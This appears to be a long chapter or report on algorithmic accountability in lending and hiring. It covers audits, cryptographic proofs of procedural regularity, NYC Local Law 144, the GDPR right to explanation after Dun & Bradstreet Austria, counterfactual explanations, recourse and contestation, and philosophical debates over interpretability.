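| Records of data and design choices, or released code | Where problems are likely | Records cannot confirm a problem or rule one out, and code may be unreadable | Partly |
| Inherently interpretable model | The whole calculation | Hard to build for some tasks, such as recognising images | Yes |
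| Post-hoc inspection | Faults that nobody was looking for | People tend to see what they expect | Partly |
| Testing before release and monitoring afterwards | Whether errors occur, and when their rate changes | Someone has to decide in advance what to measure, and the causes stay hidden | No |
| Guarantees built into the design | That a property always holds | The guarantee lapses if its assumptions are false | No |

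Chen and colleagues' credit model guarantees that a better outside risk estimate never raises the predicted risk. A regulator could rely on that without understanding the rest of the model. Monitoring has a different advantage because it can pick up many small disparities in loan decisions that a person reading explanations would miss.

The weakness of post-hoc inspection has shown up in tests. Kim and Doshi-Velez describe a study in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues, including Kim, tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. Many of the methods produced similar highlights for a trained network and for one that made random predictions. Researchers had overlooked this partly because the highlights matched their expectations.

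Records are useful for accountability because they are evidence of what people knew and chose. This use is separate from the one in the table, where records look weak because they can only suggest where to test. A test can establish that a model turns away good borrowers from group B, but the regulator needs the lender's records to find out whether the lender had seen the same result a year earlier and kept using the model.

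### Proof without disclosure

Transparency can't rule out that the lender publishes one points table and uses another. Kroll and colleagues set out to solve this problem, even for organisations with good reason to keep their rules secret, such as a tax office choosing whom to audit. Their goal, which they call procedural regularity, is that an organisation applies the same rule to everyone, fixes the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, and can reproduce any decision from the rule and the inputs.

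The lender begins by making a cryptographic commitment to its model. A program turns the model file into a short string of characters and produces an opening key. The lender publishes the string and keeps the key. Nobody can work out the model from the string, and the lender cannot later produce a different model that matches it. The lender makes similar commitments to each applicant's inputs and result.

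The lender then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Kroll and colleagues describe two millionaires who agree that the richer should pay for lunch. Such a proof lets them learn who is richer without either disclosing a fortune. The lender's proof shows that the committed model, applied to the committed inputs, gives the committed result. If a dispute reaches court, the judge can order the lender to hand over the model and the key, and confirm that nobody has swapped the model since the lender committed to it.

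A system like this might have helped Glenn Rodríguez, whose COMPAS form contained an error. A reviewer with confidential access could have rerun the committed formula with the right answer and told the parole board whether the score changed, without disclosing Northpointe's secret. The proof alone would have confirmed only that the formula had been applied correctly to the wrong answer.

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good. A lender could prove that it applied the same rule to everyone even if that rule was to refuse all applicants from a certain district. The techniques can also prove that a rule keeps some substantive promises, such as ignoring race, but variables that correlate with race can still carry the bias. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), the legal scholar Pauline Kim objected that bias often comes from broader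 social processes and not from the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, and someone still has to examine the outcomes.

### What access auditors need

An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs has black-box access. Kroll and colleagues describe it as the least powerful way to examine a system. They cite researchers who changed the sex on users' advertising profiles and found that this affected which job advertisements the users saw. The researchers could not identify the mechanism or tell whether the result would hold beyond their data. Companies can also cheat on black-box tests. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, and a lender could do something similar with a fairness test.

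Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) extend this argument to current AI systems in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With access to a model's weights and activations, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, retrain the model to see what it can do, and study how it works. With access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, they can examine how the developer built the system and decide what to test. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because finding no problems is weaker evidence of safety if the auditors could only query the system. They propose technical, physical and legal safeguards to reduce the risk of leaks, which worries developers.

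The case for giving auditors access to the developer's records is stronger than the case for giving them access to the model's internals, because auditors can use the records immediately. Access to internals becomes more useful as interpretability improves. Tripathy and Buckmann needed it to find the racial signal in Gemma 3, but a regulator would have struggled to act on a signal that might never change a real decision.

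### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has put something close to the argument from disclosure into practice. As the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains, Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

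The audits measure only differences in outcomes by race and gender, so they would miss the penalty for disability that Wang, Shen and Thaler found in language models. An auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the highest such share. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

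Few employers published an audit or the required notice. In the first weeks, Fleischer-Black found five companies' results with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators then checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices.

Employers that published no audit did not necessarily break the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city defined that phrase so narrowly that an employer can avoid coverage by giving a tool's score no more weight than other factors. Outsiders cannot check how much weight recruiters give it. A missing audit may therefore mean a violation or an exemption, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Nearly all the published audits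 reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have concluded that the law did not apply to them.

Enforcement was weak as well. The New York State Comptroller audited the city department in December 2025 and found its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A business blog, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives the audit's figures. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the state's auditors found at least 17. It had received two complaints in two years, and when the auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, the city routed only three correctly. The low number of complaints is unsurprising, since candidates who haven't been told about a tool can hardly complain about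 it.

*NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026) notes that the law remains in force in 2026, with fines starting at $500. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) told businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. That forecast concerns the department's work in general. More fines for missing audits would not by themselves make hiring tools fairer.

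An auditor can calculate the ratio with simple arithmetic, without knowing how the tool works. New York's law failed at the first premise, because employers could decide not to disclose, and at the third, because the department rarely used its powers and had none under this law to act against a biased tool with a properly published audit. Interpretable hiring tools would have fixed neither problem. They would help if an audit reported a ratio of, say, 0.6, and someone with the power to act had to find out what caused it and whether the employer could defend it.

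## Explanations for the people affected: rights, contestation and recourse

An applicant refused a loan usually cares about that one decision, while a regulator deals with everyone the lender has refused. The applicant may want to know the reason, get the decision reversed if it was wrong, or do better next time. European law now entitles many refused applicants to an explanation, mainly so that they can challenge the decision. It is much less clear whether the explanations lenders can produce help them do that.

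### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set out what the right involves in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. It had told her that it gave some socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that made her credit look very good.

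In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken data protection law. The company sent nothing further, the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, and CK sued again. The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK would need, and the expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule over the twelve months around her own.

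Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this is a genuine right to an explanation. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, plainly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from this duty. Sending a complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough either, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that in a case like CK's it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is roughly a counterfactual explanation.

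The Court therefore requires information to be intelligible as well as disclosed. A lender that published the weights of its neural network would still owe each refused applicant an explanation.

A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret. In Wisconsin, by contrast, even the sentencing judge does not know how COMPAS calculates a defendant's score.

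The judgment is weaker on verification. The Vienna court had worried that a company could give a false explanation without anyone noticing. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list, but it said the company must explain any difference between the profile it really used and the result it sent CK. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court still has to settle the dispute, so CK had to go back to Vienna more than five years after her first victory.

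The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The Court reads this broadly. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, it held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the score recommends. The decision may fall outside the rule if a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence.

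### The law in December 2026

Three other laws give refused borrowers reasons of some kind, in different circumstances.

| Law | When it applies to a refused borrower | What the borrower can ask for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A program made the decision alone, or the lender drew strongly on an automated score | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | In force |
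| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The lender relied on a high-risk AI system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably of no use before 2 December 2027 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 | The lender used automated processing to assess whether the borrower could repay | An explanation and a human review | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender refused credit | The specific main reasons | In force |

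Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in one respect, since it also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as a high-risk use. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. A few days before that date, lawmakers amended the Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. As amended, *Article 113* delays the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it may already apply. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, so it is hard to use until the classification rules take effect.

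The Consumer Credit Directive is closer to what a refused borrower needs, because it combines the explanation with human review of the lender's decision. But it excludes loans secured on a home, so it would not help the home-credit lender's applicants.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific reasons, and these must be the factors it actually considered. Under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Act does not require the lender to reconsider, but people can dispute errors in their credit files under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

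### The argument from self-advocacy

These laws could exist for practical reasons even if nobody had a moral right to an explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in 2022 that people do have one. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) discusses her argument and its critics.

Vredenburgh begins with people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after their own interests when dealing with an institution. People need to plan around the institution's rules and challenge the mistakes it has made. Both require knowing the rules and how the institution applied them. If this interest is important enough to justify the burden of explaining, institutions have a duty to explain, and the people they judge have a right to an explanation.

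Vredenburgh's example is Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder. Reports from his earlier jobs indicated that the disorder had not affected his work, but they could help him only if he knew that the test had counted against him.

Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) object that a right to explanation demands far more transparency of algorithms than people expect from service companies, public policy or even good scientific practice. Taylor also doubts that the explanations would help, because they can miss the context of a decision or the factors that made the difference. Grote and Paulo (2025) add that most people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to use such explanations.

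Among the critics, Taylor would assess what the models do to society, and Grote and Paulo would have independent institutions establish that the models are safe, much as regulators do with medicines. Karlan and Kugelberg deny that the right exists. Grote, now more sympathetic to explanation, replies with Huang that all these positions leave out the individual's agency. For example, a model can pass every test of its average performance and still reject an applicant because a clerk entered another person's debts.

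The complaint about a double standard is weak in lending, because American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, when people made most of the decisions. The objection that explanations do not help is more serious, because self-advocacy justifies a right to explanation only if people can act on the explanations they receive.

Counterfactual explanations seem promising because they are easy to produce, don't require access to the model's internals, and are easy to understand. For example, a person can be told that an extra $5,000 of income would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues proposed them partly to help people contest decisions, but did not show when a challenge should succeed.

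### Recourse

An explanation can help someone seek recourse or contest a decision. Seeking recourse means accepting the decision and changing one's circumstances to get a different one, while contesting it means challenging it as wrong to have it reversed. A rejected applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 a year would have been enough could seek recourse by looking for a better-paid job, or contest the decision by showing that they already earn £46,000.

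Most technical research has been about recourse. Counterfactuals can suggest changes that nobody can make. They can also mislead people about feasible changes, because most methods treat the inputs as independent. Suppose an applicant is told to earn £4,000 more and save £2,000 more. If they usually save half of any pay rise, they need only the higher salary, so the explanation makes the task look harder than it is. Huang and Grote describe a proposal by Karimi and others to model how the inputs affect each other and then look for the easiest action, rather than the nearest set of input values.

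*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes the aim of recourse as changing both the decision and the fact it concerns, so that the applicant gets the loan and then repays it. Raising a credit limit to improve a debt ratio changes only the decision.

People value recourse because it lets them plan. But it also lets the lender steer applicants by choosing which changes to recommend, and it puts the work on them. That burden is reasonable if the refusal was right, but if the lender misread the file, advice on how to become a better borrower does not correct the mistake.

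### Three standards for one refusal

What would it mean for the refusal to be wrong? Freiesleben and colleagues answer by comparing the actual decision with two standards that the lender already accepts. Take an invented applicant, Maria. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 80%. In symbols:

normatively correct decision: approve if y = 1

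epistemically correct decision: approve if p(x) > τ

actual decision: approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here y is 1 if Maria would repay and 0 if she would not, x stands for her true details, and p(x) is the real chance that someone with those details repays. The threshold τ is 80%. The lender does not know p(x), so it applies a model's estimate, p̂, to x̃, the details in its file, which may contain mistakes.

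Maria's file shows £14,000 of debt, but she owes only £4,000.

| Decision | What it depends on | Maria's case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether she would repay | She would | Approve |
| Epistemically correct | How often people with her true details repay | 86% | Approve |
| Actual | What the model estimates from her file | 74% | Refuse |

The refusal fails both standards, but a decision can fail only one. If Maria's file were accurate and she later lost her job and defaulted, approving her would have been epistemically correct but normatively incorrect. The lender accepted that risk when it chose a threshold below 100%.

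"Normatively correct" is a slightly misleading name, because it means only that the decision matches what the lender is trying to do. Someone who thinks that 80% is too strict, or that the model perpetuates past discrimination, may have a good moral complaint, but these definitions don't capture it. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such complaints aside. They want grounds that a lender would have to accept by its own standards, since most disputes never reach a court.

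### Why common explanations find errors only nearby

People usually expect an explanation to help them contest a decision by revealing something that clashes with common sense. They take the clash to show that the model is wrong, and conclude that the lender should reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a clash can show that the model is wrong about someone similar to the applicant, but not that it shows the model is wrong about the applicant.

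They prove this with a toy model. Each applicant has a score equal to their true chance of repaying, and the lender wants to approve everyone at 50% or above. The model instead approves only people between 25% and 75%. It refuses an applicant at 20%, who then learns that a score just above 25% would have been enough. The applicant could fairly object that the lender should treat two such similar people alike, but the lender should refuse both, because both are below 50%. The mistake exposed by the counterfactual is the approval of people just above 25%.

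LIME has a related problem with the same model. Around a score of 60%, the model's estimate falls as the true chance of repaying rises, so LIME shows being a safer borrower as counting against the applicant. The estimates there really are wrong, but the model correctly approves everyone in that neighbourhood, so nobody there has a decision to overturn.

Something similar happened with real records when Freiesleben and colleagues trained a large decision tree on a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted them if they had asked for 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money helped. This is absurd, and the applicant would be right to distrust the model, but the result does not show whether the mistake was to refuse the smaller loan or to approve the larger one.

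(A lender would be unlikely to use this tree. It was right about 68% of borrowers, and since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have done better.)

The third method, Anchors, looks for conditions that almost guarantee the model's decision for similar applicants. A smaller tree trained on the same data refused all 83 people in it who had a certain checking-account status and wanted a loan of more than 31 months. If we are confident that people with good savings should get long loans anyway, then the model must be wrong about the ten borrowers who meet these conditions and have good savings, but this doesn't help any other refused applicant.

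The argument is less convincing for an applicant who is covered by the common-sense rule about savings. If the rule is correct, the refusal itself was wrong, and not only a decision about a similar applicant. In the counterexample that Freiesleben and colleagues give for Anchors, the decision stands because the applicant falls outside the rule. An applicant whom the rule does cover can make the case with just the rule and the refusal letter, so the anchor adds nothing to it.

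Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, goes too far in arguing that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation and not the model. Leonelli's reason is that the explanation has no formal relationship to the model's reasoning. But Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if LIME's weighted sum fits the model closely enough, and weights an input in a direction that is certainly wrong, then the model's estimates must be wrong for someone similar to the person whose case is explained. The explanation therefore provides evidence about the model, but too little to reverse a particular decision.

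### Evidence that should reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that a lender should accept as grounds for reversal.

Wrong data is the simplest ground for contesting a decision. Maria proves she owes £4,000, the lender runs the model again with the right figure, and the estimate rises above 80%. The lender could object only by doubting its own model. Applicants need a copy of the data in their file to find such errors, since some of it comes from credit agencies or public records they have never seen. Freiesleben and colleagues also want applicants to have "what-if" access, which would let them try a limited number of other inputs and see whether a correction matters.

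The next kind of evidence comes from other models the lender could have used. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that a dataset usually permits many models of about equal accuracy. Arbitrary choices in training, such as the initial random numbers, can affect which one the lender gets, and the models can make different predictions about the same person.

Suppose that Maria's file was accurate after all, and that the lender trains ten equally good models. Six refuse her and four approve her. If the right decision is to approve her, six of the models are wrong, and if it is to refuse her, four are wrong. Either way, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of getting her case wrong:

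chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

The 40% figure describes how the lender picks models, not the chance that Maria's refusal is wrong. If refusing her is right, all six models that refused her are right. The formula can also understate a strong case. If nine models would approve Maria and the lender happens to use the tenth, the guaranteed chance of error falls to 10%, although she now has a much better argument. She would do better to quote the nine-to-one split. Freiesleben and colleagues add that the lender should draw the models at random, without regard to the applicant's details, which would stop it from choosing ten that agree.

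Finally, the lender may have ignored a fact that would have changed its decision. Maria might have just signed a permanent employment contract, which is not one of the model's inputs. Suppose 76% of people with her recorded details repay, but 88% of those who also have such a contract do. The model's prediction was correct given the information it used, but the lender now knows about the contract, and a reasonable person uses all the relevant evidence available. However, the lender has no model that includes employment contracts, so Maria has to persuade a member of staff that hers matters enough to change the decision.

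Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a proof that extra evidence, if the lender uses it optimally, never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. As stated, the proof works only for an approval threshold of 50%. Suppose the threshold is 80% and 200 applicants each have an 81% chance of repaying. The lender approves them all, and 38 default. If it had first learned a fact that split them into 100 people with a 79% chance and 100 with an 83% chance, it would have refused the first group, 79 of whom would have repaid, and approved the second, 17 of whom would have defaulted. It would then have made 96 wrong decisions instead of 38.

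The lender still gains. Its threshold of 80% implies that a bad loan costs it four times as much as a lost customer, and on that scale its losses fall from 152 to 147. But more evidence does not always help applicants as a group. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting each applicant decide whether to submit more, which is safer, though a lender will take into account that people send only what helps them.

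### Does European law already provide this evidence?

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably gives people a right to all of it. The case is strongest for the data in the file. The Court of Justice confirmed in CK's case that the right of access lets people check whether their data are correct, and that this is separate from the right to an explanation. The right most useful to Maria is therefore the right to check her data, which has little to do with explaining models.

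The Article 22 right to express a point of view fits the submission of new facts reasonably well, though it does not guarantee that the lender will change its decision. What-if access also has some support. The Court suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result, but it did not say that people may choose which differences to ask about.

The argument is weakest for disagreement among models. Freiesleben and colleagues treat this disagreement as part of understanding how uncertain the decision was, and cite a passage in the GDPR's preamble on minimising errors. But the Court described a right to learn about the procedure "actually applied", and the lender did not use the other nine models. Training them would also cost money, and each might need its own fairness checks. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a lender can't afford to support contestation, perhaps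 it should not automate the decision.

### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because their standard is lower. They distinguish information sufficient to start a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision, and they count a decision as contestable if the applicant can get it reviewed. An odd result like the one in the German data might well meet this standard, because it shows a serious fault close to the applicant's case that someone should look into.

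The grounds for a challenge also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. If a rejected candidate would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that can be enough for a challenge. The candidate does not have to show that the model discriminates against the whole group. The counterfactual would be less decisive in Behm's case. It would establish that he was rejected because of the personality test, but he would still have to show that his illness explained the test result and was irrelevant to the work.

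Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. In an example from Huang and Grote, a model rejects a job candidate named Kenji, who would have got the job if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. A program that searches for the smallest change will report only the experience, which gives Kenji good recourse but hides the discrimination. Recourse depends on things people can change, so it needs almost the opposite information from a complaint of discrimination, which is mostly about things they can't.

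Protected attributes also need to be tested in combination. Being white or being a man might not have helped a candidate, but being both might have. Two attributes require three tests and five require 31, even if each attribute has only two values. An employer that chooses which results to send can also leave out the damaging ones, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". Like any paired test on race, these counterfactuals also miss discrimination through a proxy such as postcode.

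Counterfactuals are also a roundabout way to find wrong data. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whom a bank refuses a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can see that her actual ratio already is. But it might instead tell her how much larger a deposit she would need. It would be easier and more reliable for the bank to show her the record and ask if it is right.

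In another example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he is vegan. This pattern is sensible, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a shortage of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which pattern the model relied on, and so which fact about himself to bring up, although it does not prove that the prediction is wrong. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his diagnosis is the neglected evidence that the counterfactual helped him find.

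### Queries and case workers

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask several counterfactual questions of their own, instead of having a program choose one for them. Kenji could ask about race directly, and Behm could ask about the personality test. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend much the same what-if access. An applicant could in effect run a paired test on their own application, though the result would cover only that case and not how the model treats groups.

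The number of questions has to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. An applicant limited to ten questions might waste them, and Behm might never have thought to ask about the test. Huang and Grote therefore adopt Vredenburgh's suggestion that case workers should help people decide what to ask and what to do with the answers. They compare the case worker to a doctor who asks a patient with headaches about things the patient would not have thought to mention.

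This makes the right more useful but weakens the argument that it costs little. Counterfactuals work for contestation mainly with an expert's help, although they were meant to answer the critics' objections about cost and expertise. Huang and Grote acknowledge this and leave open how much cost is tolerable. They also warn that already well-off people are best placed to game a model they understand.

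Their proposal assumes that the model makes the decision alone. If a loan officer has the final say, the applicant also needs to know whether and how the officer used the model's estimate. The officer might have ignored a sound estimate or corrected a bad one, and querying the model would not reveal either.

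## Should explanation begin from social aims or from the model's internals?

Huang and Grote started from what a refused applicant needs to do, then looked for an explanation that would help. Many researchers in mechanistic interpretability first try to find out what a network computes and leave the uses for that knowledge until later. A lender with a limited budget has to choose where to start, and the choice affects which tools it builds and what it counts as success.

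### The argument from aims

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people should stop treating opaque models as a problem in their own right. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. "Interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms.
2. In many cases, people want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination.
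3. People can pursue those ends in ways that do not involve interpreting an algorithm.
4. Anyone who makes interpretability the problem has therefore mistaken one possible solution for the problem, and will overlook other solutions.

Suppose the home-credit lender worries that it refuses too many good borrowers from group B. If its managers ask for an interpretable model, the developers will compare explanation tools. If the managers instead ask how to stop refusing good borrowers, somebody may suggest lending small amounts to a random sample of applicants the model would refuse and seeing who repays, which would give the lender the repayment records it lacks.

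The most disputed premise is that "interpretability" has no precise meaning. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, lists three things a person might want to understand: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, and the reasons that would justify it. An account of the inner workings may not supply the reasons. Krishnan compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired.

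Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. If they are right, a researcher can say exactly whether an explanation is faithful, though a faithful explanation may still be too hard for any applicant to follow. Krishnan's conclusion doesn't really need the disputed premise, because interpretability could still be only one of several means to an end even if everyone agreed on what the word meant.

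People tend to want interpretability for the sake of something else, but informational fairness is an exception because it is partly about the explanation itself.

Whether a social aim can be met without interpreting the model depends on the aim. Checking for equal approval rates, for example, requires only counting. *Trust in AI* (2022) similarly argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interacting with a black box is both. Interaction may be enough for a doctor who uses the same program every day, but a borrower who applies for a mortgage twice in a lifetime has little chance to learn how reliable the lender's model is.

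Krishnan seems right to warn about priorities, but does not claim to have a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

### Rules that people can read but not judge

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, also start from aims. But they think law and policy need explanations of models, even though such explanations are not enough. They distinguish inscrutable models, which people cannot follow even when they can inspect them, from nonintuitive models, which may be fully readable but rely on statistical relationships that make no sense to the reader.

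Suppose the lender's points table takes off 12 points if an applicant opened a store card in the spring. Any applicant can understand this rule, but nobody can say why it should predict default. The table would look the same whether the rule reflected a real pattern in how people borrow before a house move, a fluke in 10,000 records, or a chain of shops that mostly serves group B.

According to Selbst and Barocas, when people are given a description of a rule, they usually judge it by intuition without noticing. This works well in extreme cases, such as accepting missed payments as a reason to refuse a loan or rejecting snow as a reason to call an animal a wolf. But machine learning is valuable partly because it finds true patterns that nobody would have guessed, and people cannot tell these from flukes by intuition.

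Selbst and Barocas want the lender to explain how it came to build the model this way, including the options it rejected and the constraints it worked under. A formula fitted to the FICO data, for example, does not show why the developers counted borrowers as failures at 90 days late rather than 30, or whether anyone checked how that choice affected group B, but their documents might. When nobody can tell whether a rule is reasonable, Selbst and Barocas think evidence of care and thought can sometimes justify it.

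That last step is the weakest, because careful people can build an unfair model and the lender writes its own documents. Evidence of care is more useful to a regulator for deciding whether to blame the lender than for judging whether the store-card rule is sound.

### Explanations that lie outside the model

Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, argue that some outputs need a "socio-structural" explanation, one that refers to the institutions and inequalities around the system. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, a teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A for an original and thoughtful paper. The quality of her paper does not fully explain her grade, because a second paper just as original could not also have earned an A. A full explanation has to mention the quota and the fact that hers was the best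 paper in the class.

Their main case is a program that US hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the program gave Black patients lower risk scores than White patients with equal needs. It used the cost of care as a stand-in for need, but care for Black patients cost an average of $1,800 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

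Suppose two patients, one White and one Black, each have four chronic conditions. Care costs $9,000 a year for the White patient and $7,200 for the Black patient. If the hospital offers help to everyone whose expected cost is above $8,000, only the White patient gets it. A feature attribution would correctly show that past costs mattered most. A complete account of the program's calculation would also be true, but it would reveal no malfunction, because the program predicts costs correctly. The fault is in treating low costs as a sign of good health when they partly result from poor access to care.

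Knowing why costs are misleading helps developers choose a better measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing how sick patients with the same score were, and their remedy was to train the program on a better measure. Someone could object that the hospitals didn't need any social theory for this, since both steps require knowing only that costs are misleading, not why. But a developer who knew only that might switch to the number of hospital visits, which poor access to care would also reduce.

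In another example, Smart and Kasirzadeh imagine a hiring model that subtracts 0.1 points for each year of a long career gap. Of the women who apply, 40% have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, compared with 10% of the men, whose gaps average one year. The average penalty is therefore 0.10 points for women and 0.01 for men. To calculate this, an auditor needs the weight from inside the model and the applicants' career histories from outside it. To understand those histories, the auditor also needs to know who usually looks after children.

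Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that such explanations are not always useful, and that they are hard to produce because they require sociological knowledge that many developers lack.

### Stakeholders first

Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, turn the approach into a sequence of steps. Developers begin by listing the people who need to understand the system. For each of them, they choose a goal: validity, trust, fairness, privacy, learning and support, or recourse. They then define a purpose, usually a question that the person needs answered. They pick a method last, deciding whether to explain the data, the algorithm or the outcome, and whether to cover one case or the whole system. Bell and colleagues object to the more common order, in which researchers invent a method and then look for people it might help.

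For the home-credit lender, the result might look like this:

| Who | Goal | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's developers | Validity | Does the model rely on anything absurd? | A readable model, or feature attributions for many applications |
| A regulator | Fairness | Do approval or error rates differ between groups, and why? | An outcome audit, then an account of the whole model if there is a gap |
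| An applicant who suspects a mistake | Contestation | Which data did the lender use, and would a correction change the result? | A copy of the file, and a new run with the corrected data |
| An applicant who accepts the refusal | Recourse | What could I change? | A counterfactual explanation limited to things the applicant can alter |

Bell and colleagues classify both applicants under recourse, but the applicants need different information. A lender that started by choosing an explanation method might have bought a feature attribution tool and sent the same chart to all four recipients. The regulator would have learned little about error rates from the chart, and the applicant with a mistake in their file would have had no way to find the mistake.

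Bell and colleagues illustrate their approach with a model that Portugal's national employment agency uses to rate unemployed people as being at low, medium or high risk of staying out of work for a year or more. Job counsellors see the rating, along with SHAP values for the factors that most affected it, and decide whom to send for training or other help. Officials at the agency received a bias audit of the whole model. Nobody designed an explanation for the unemployed people, although someone rated low risk could be missing out on help and might have good reason to appeal.

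The explanations made counsellors more confident in their decisions but somewhat lowered the quality of those decisions. Bell and colleagues call this counter-intuitive. It is also a problem for their approach, because the developers had considered the counsellors and given them the sensible goal of learning and support. Naming an audience and a goal did not ensure that the method served either, so someone still had to measure the decisions.

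Bell and colleagues want developers to lead in drawing up the list, because developers understand the tools and can do the work at the lowest cost. That would leave a lender's own staff to decide whose questions count, and the Portuguese case shows whom they might forget.

### The argument from internals

Social aims do not show how a model works. Interviewing a hundred applicants who want to challenge a refusal would not reveal whether the model relied on their postcodes. Someone has to examine the model to find that out. They may discover that no explanation is short, useful and true at once, and a team that has already promised applicants an explanation will be tempted to send one anyway.

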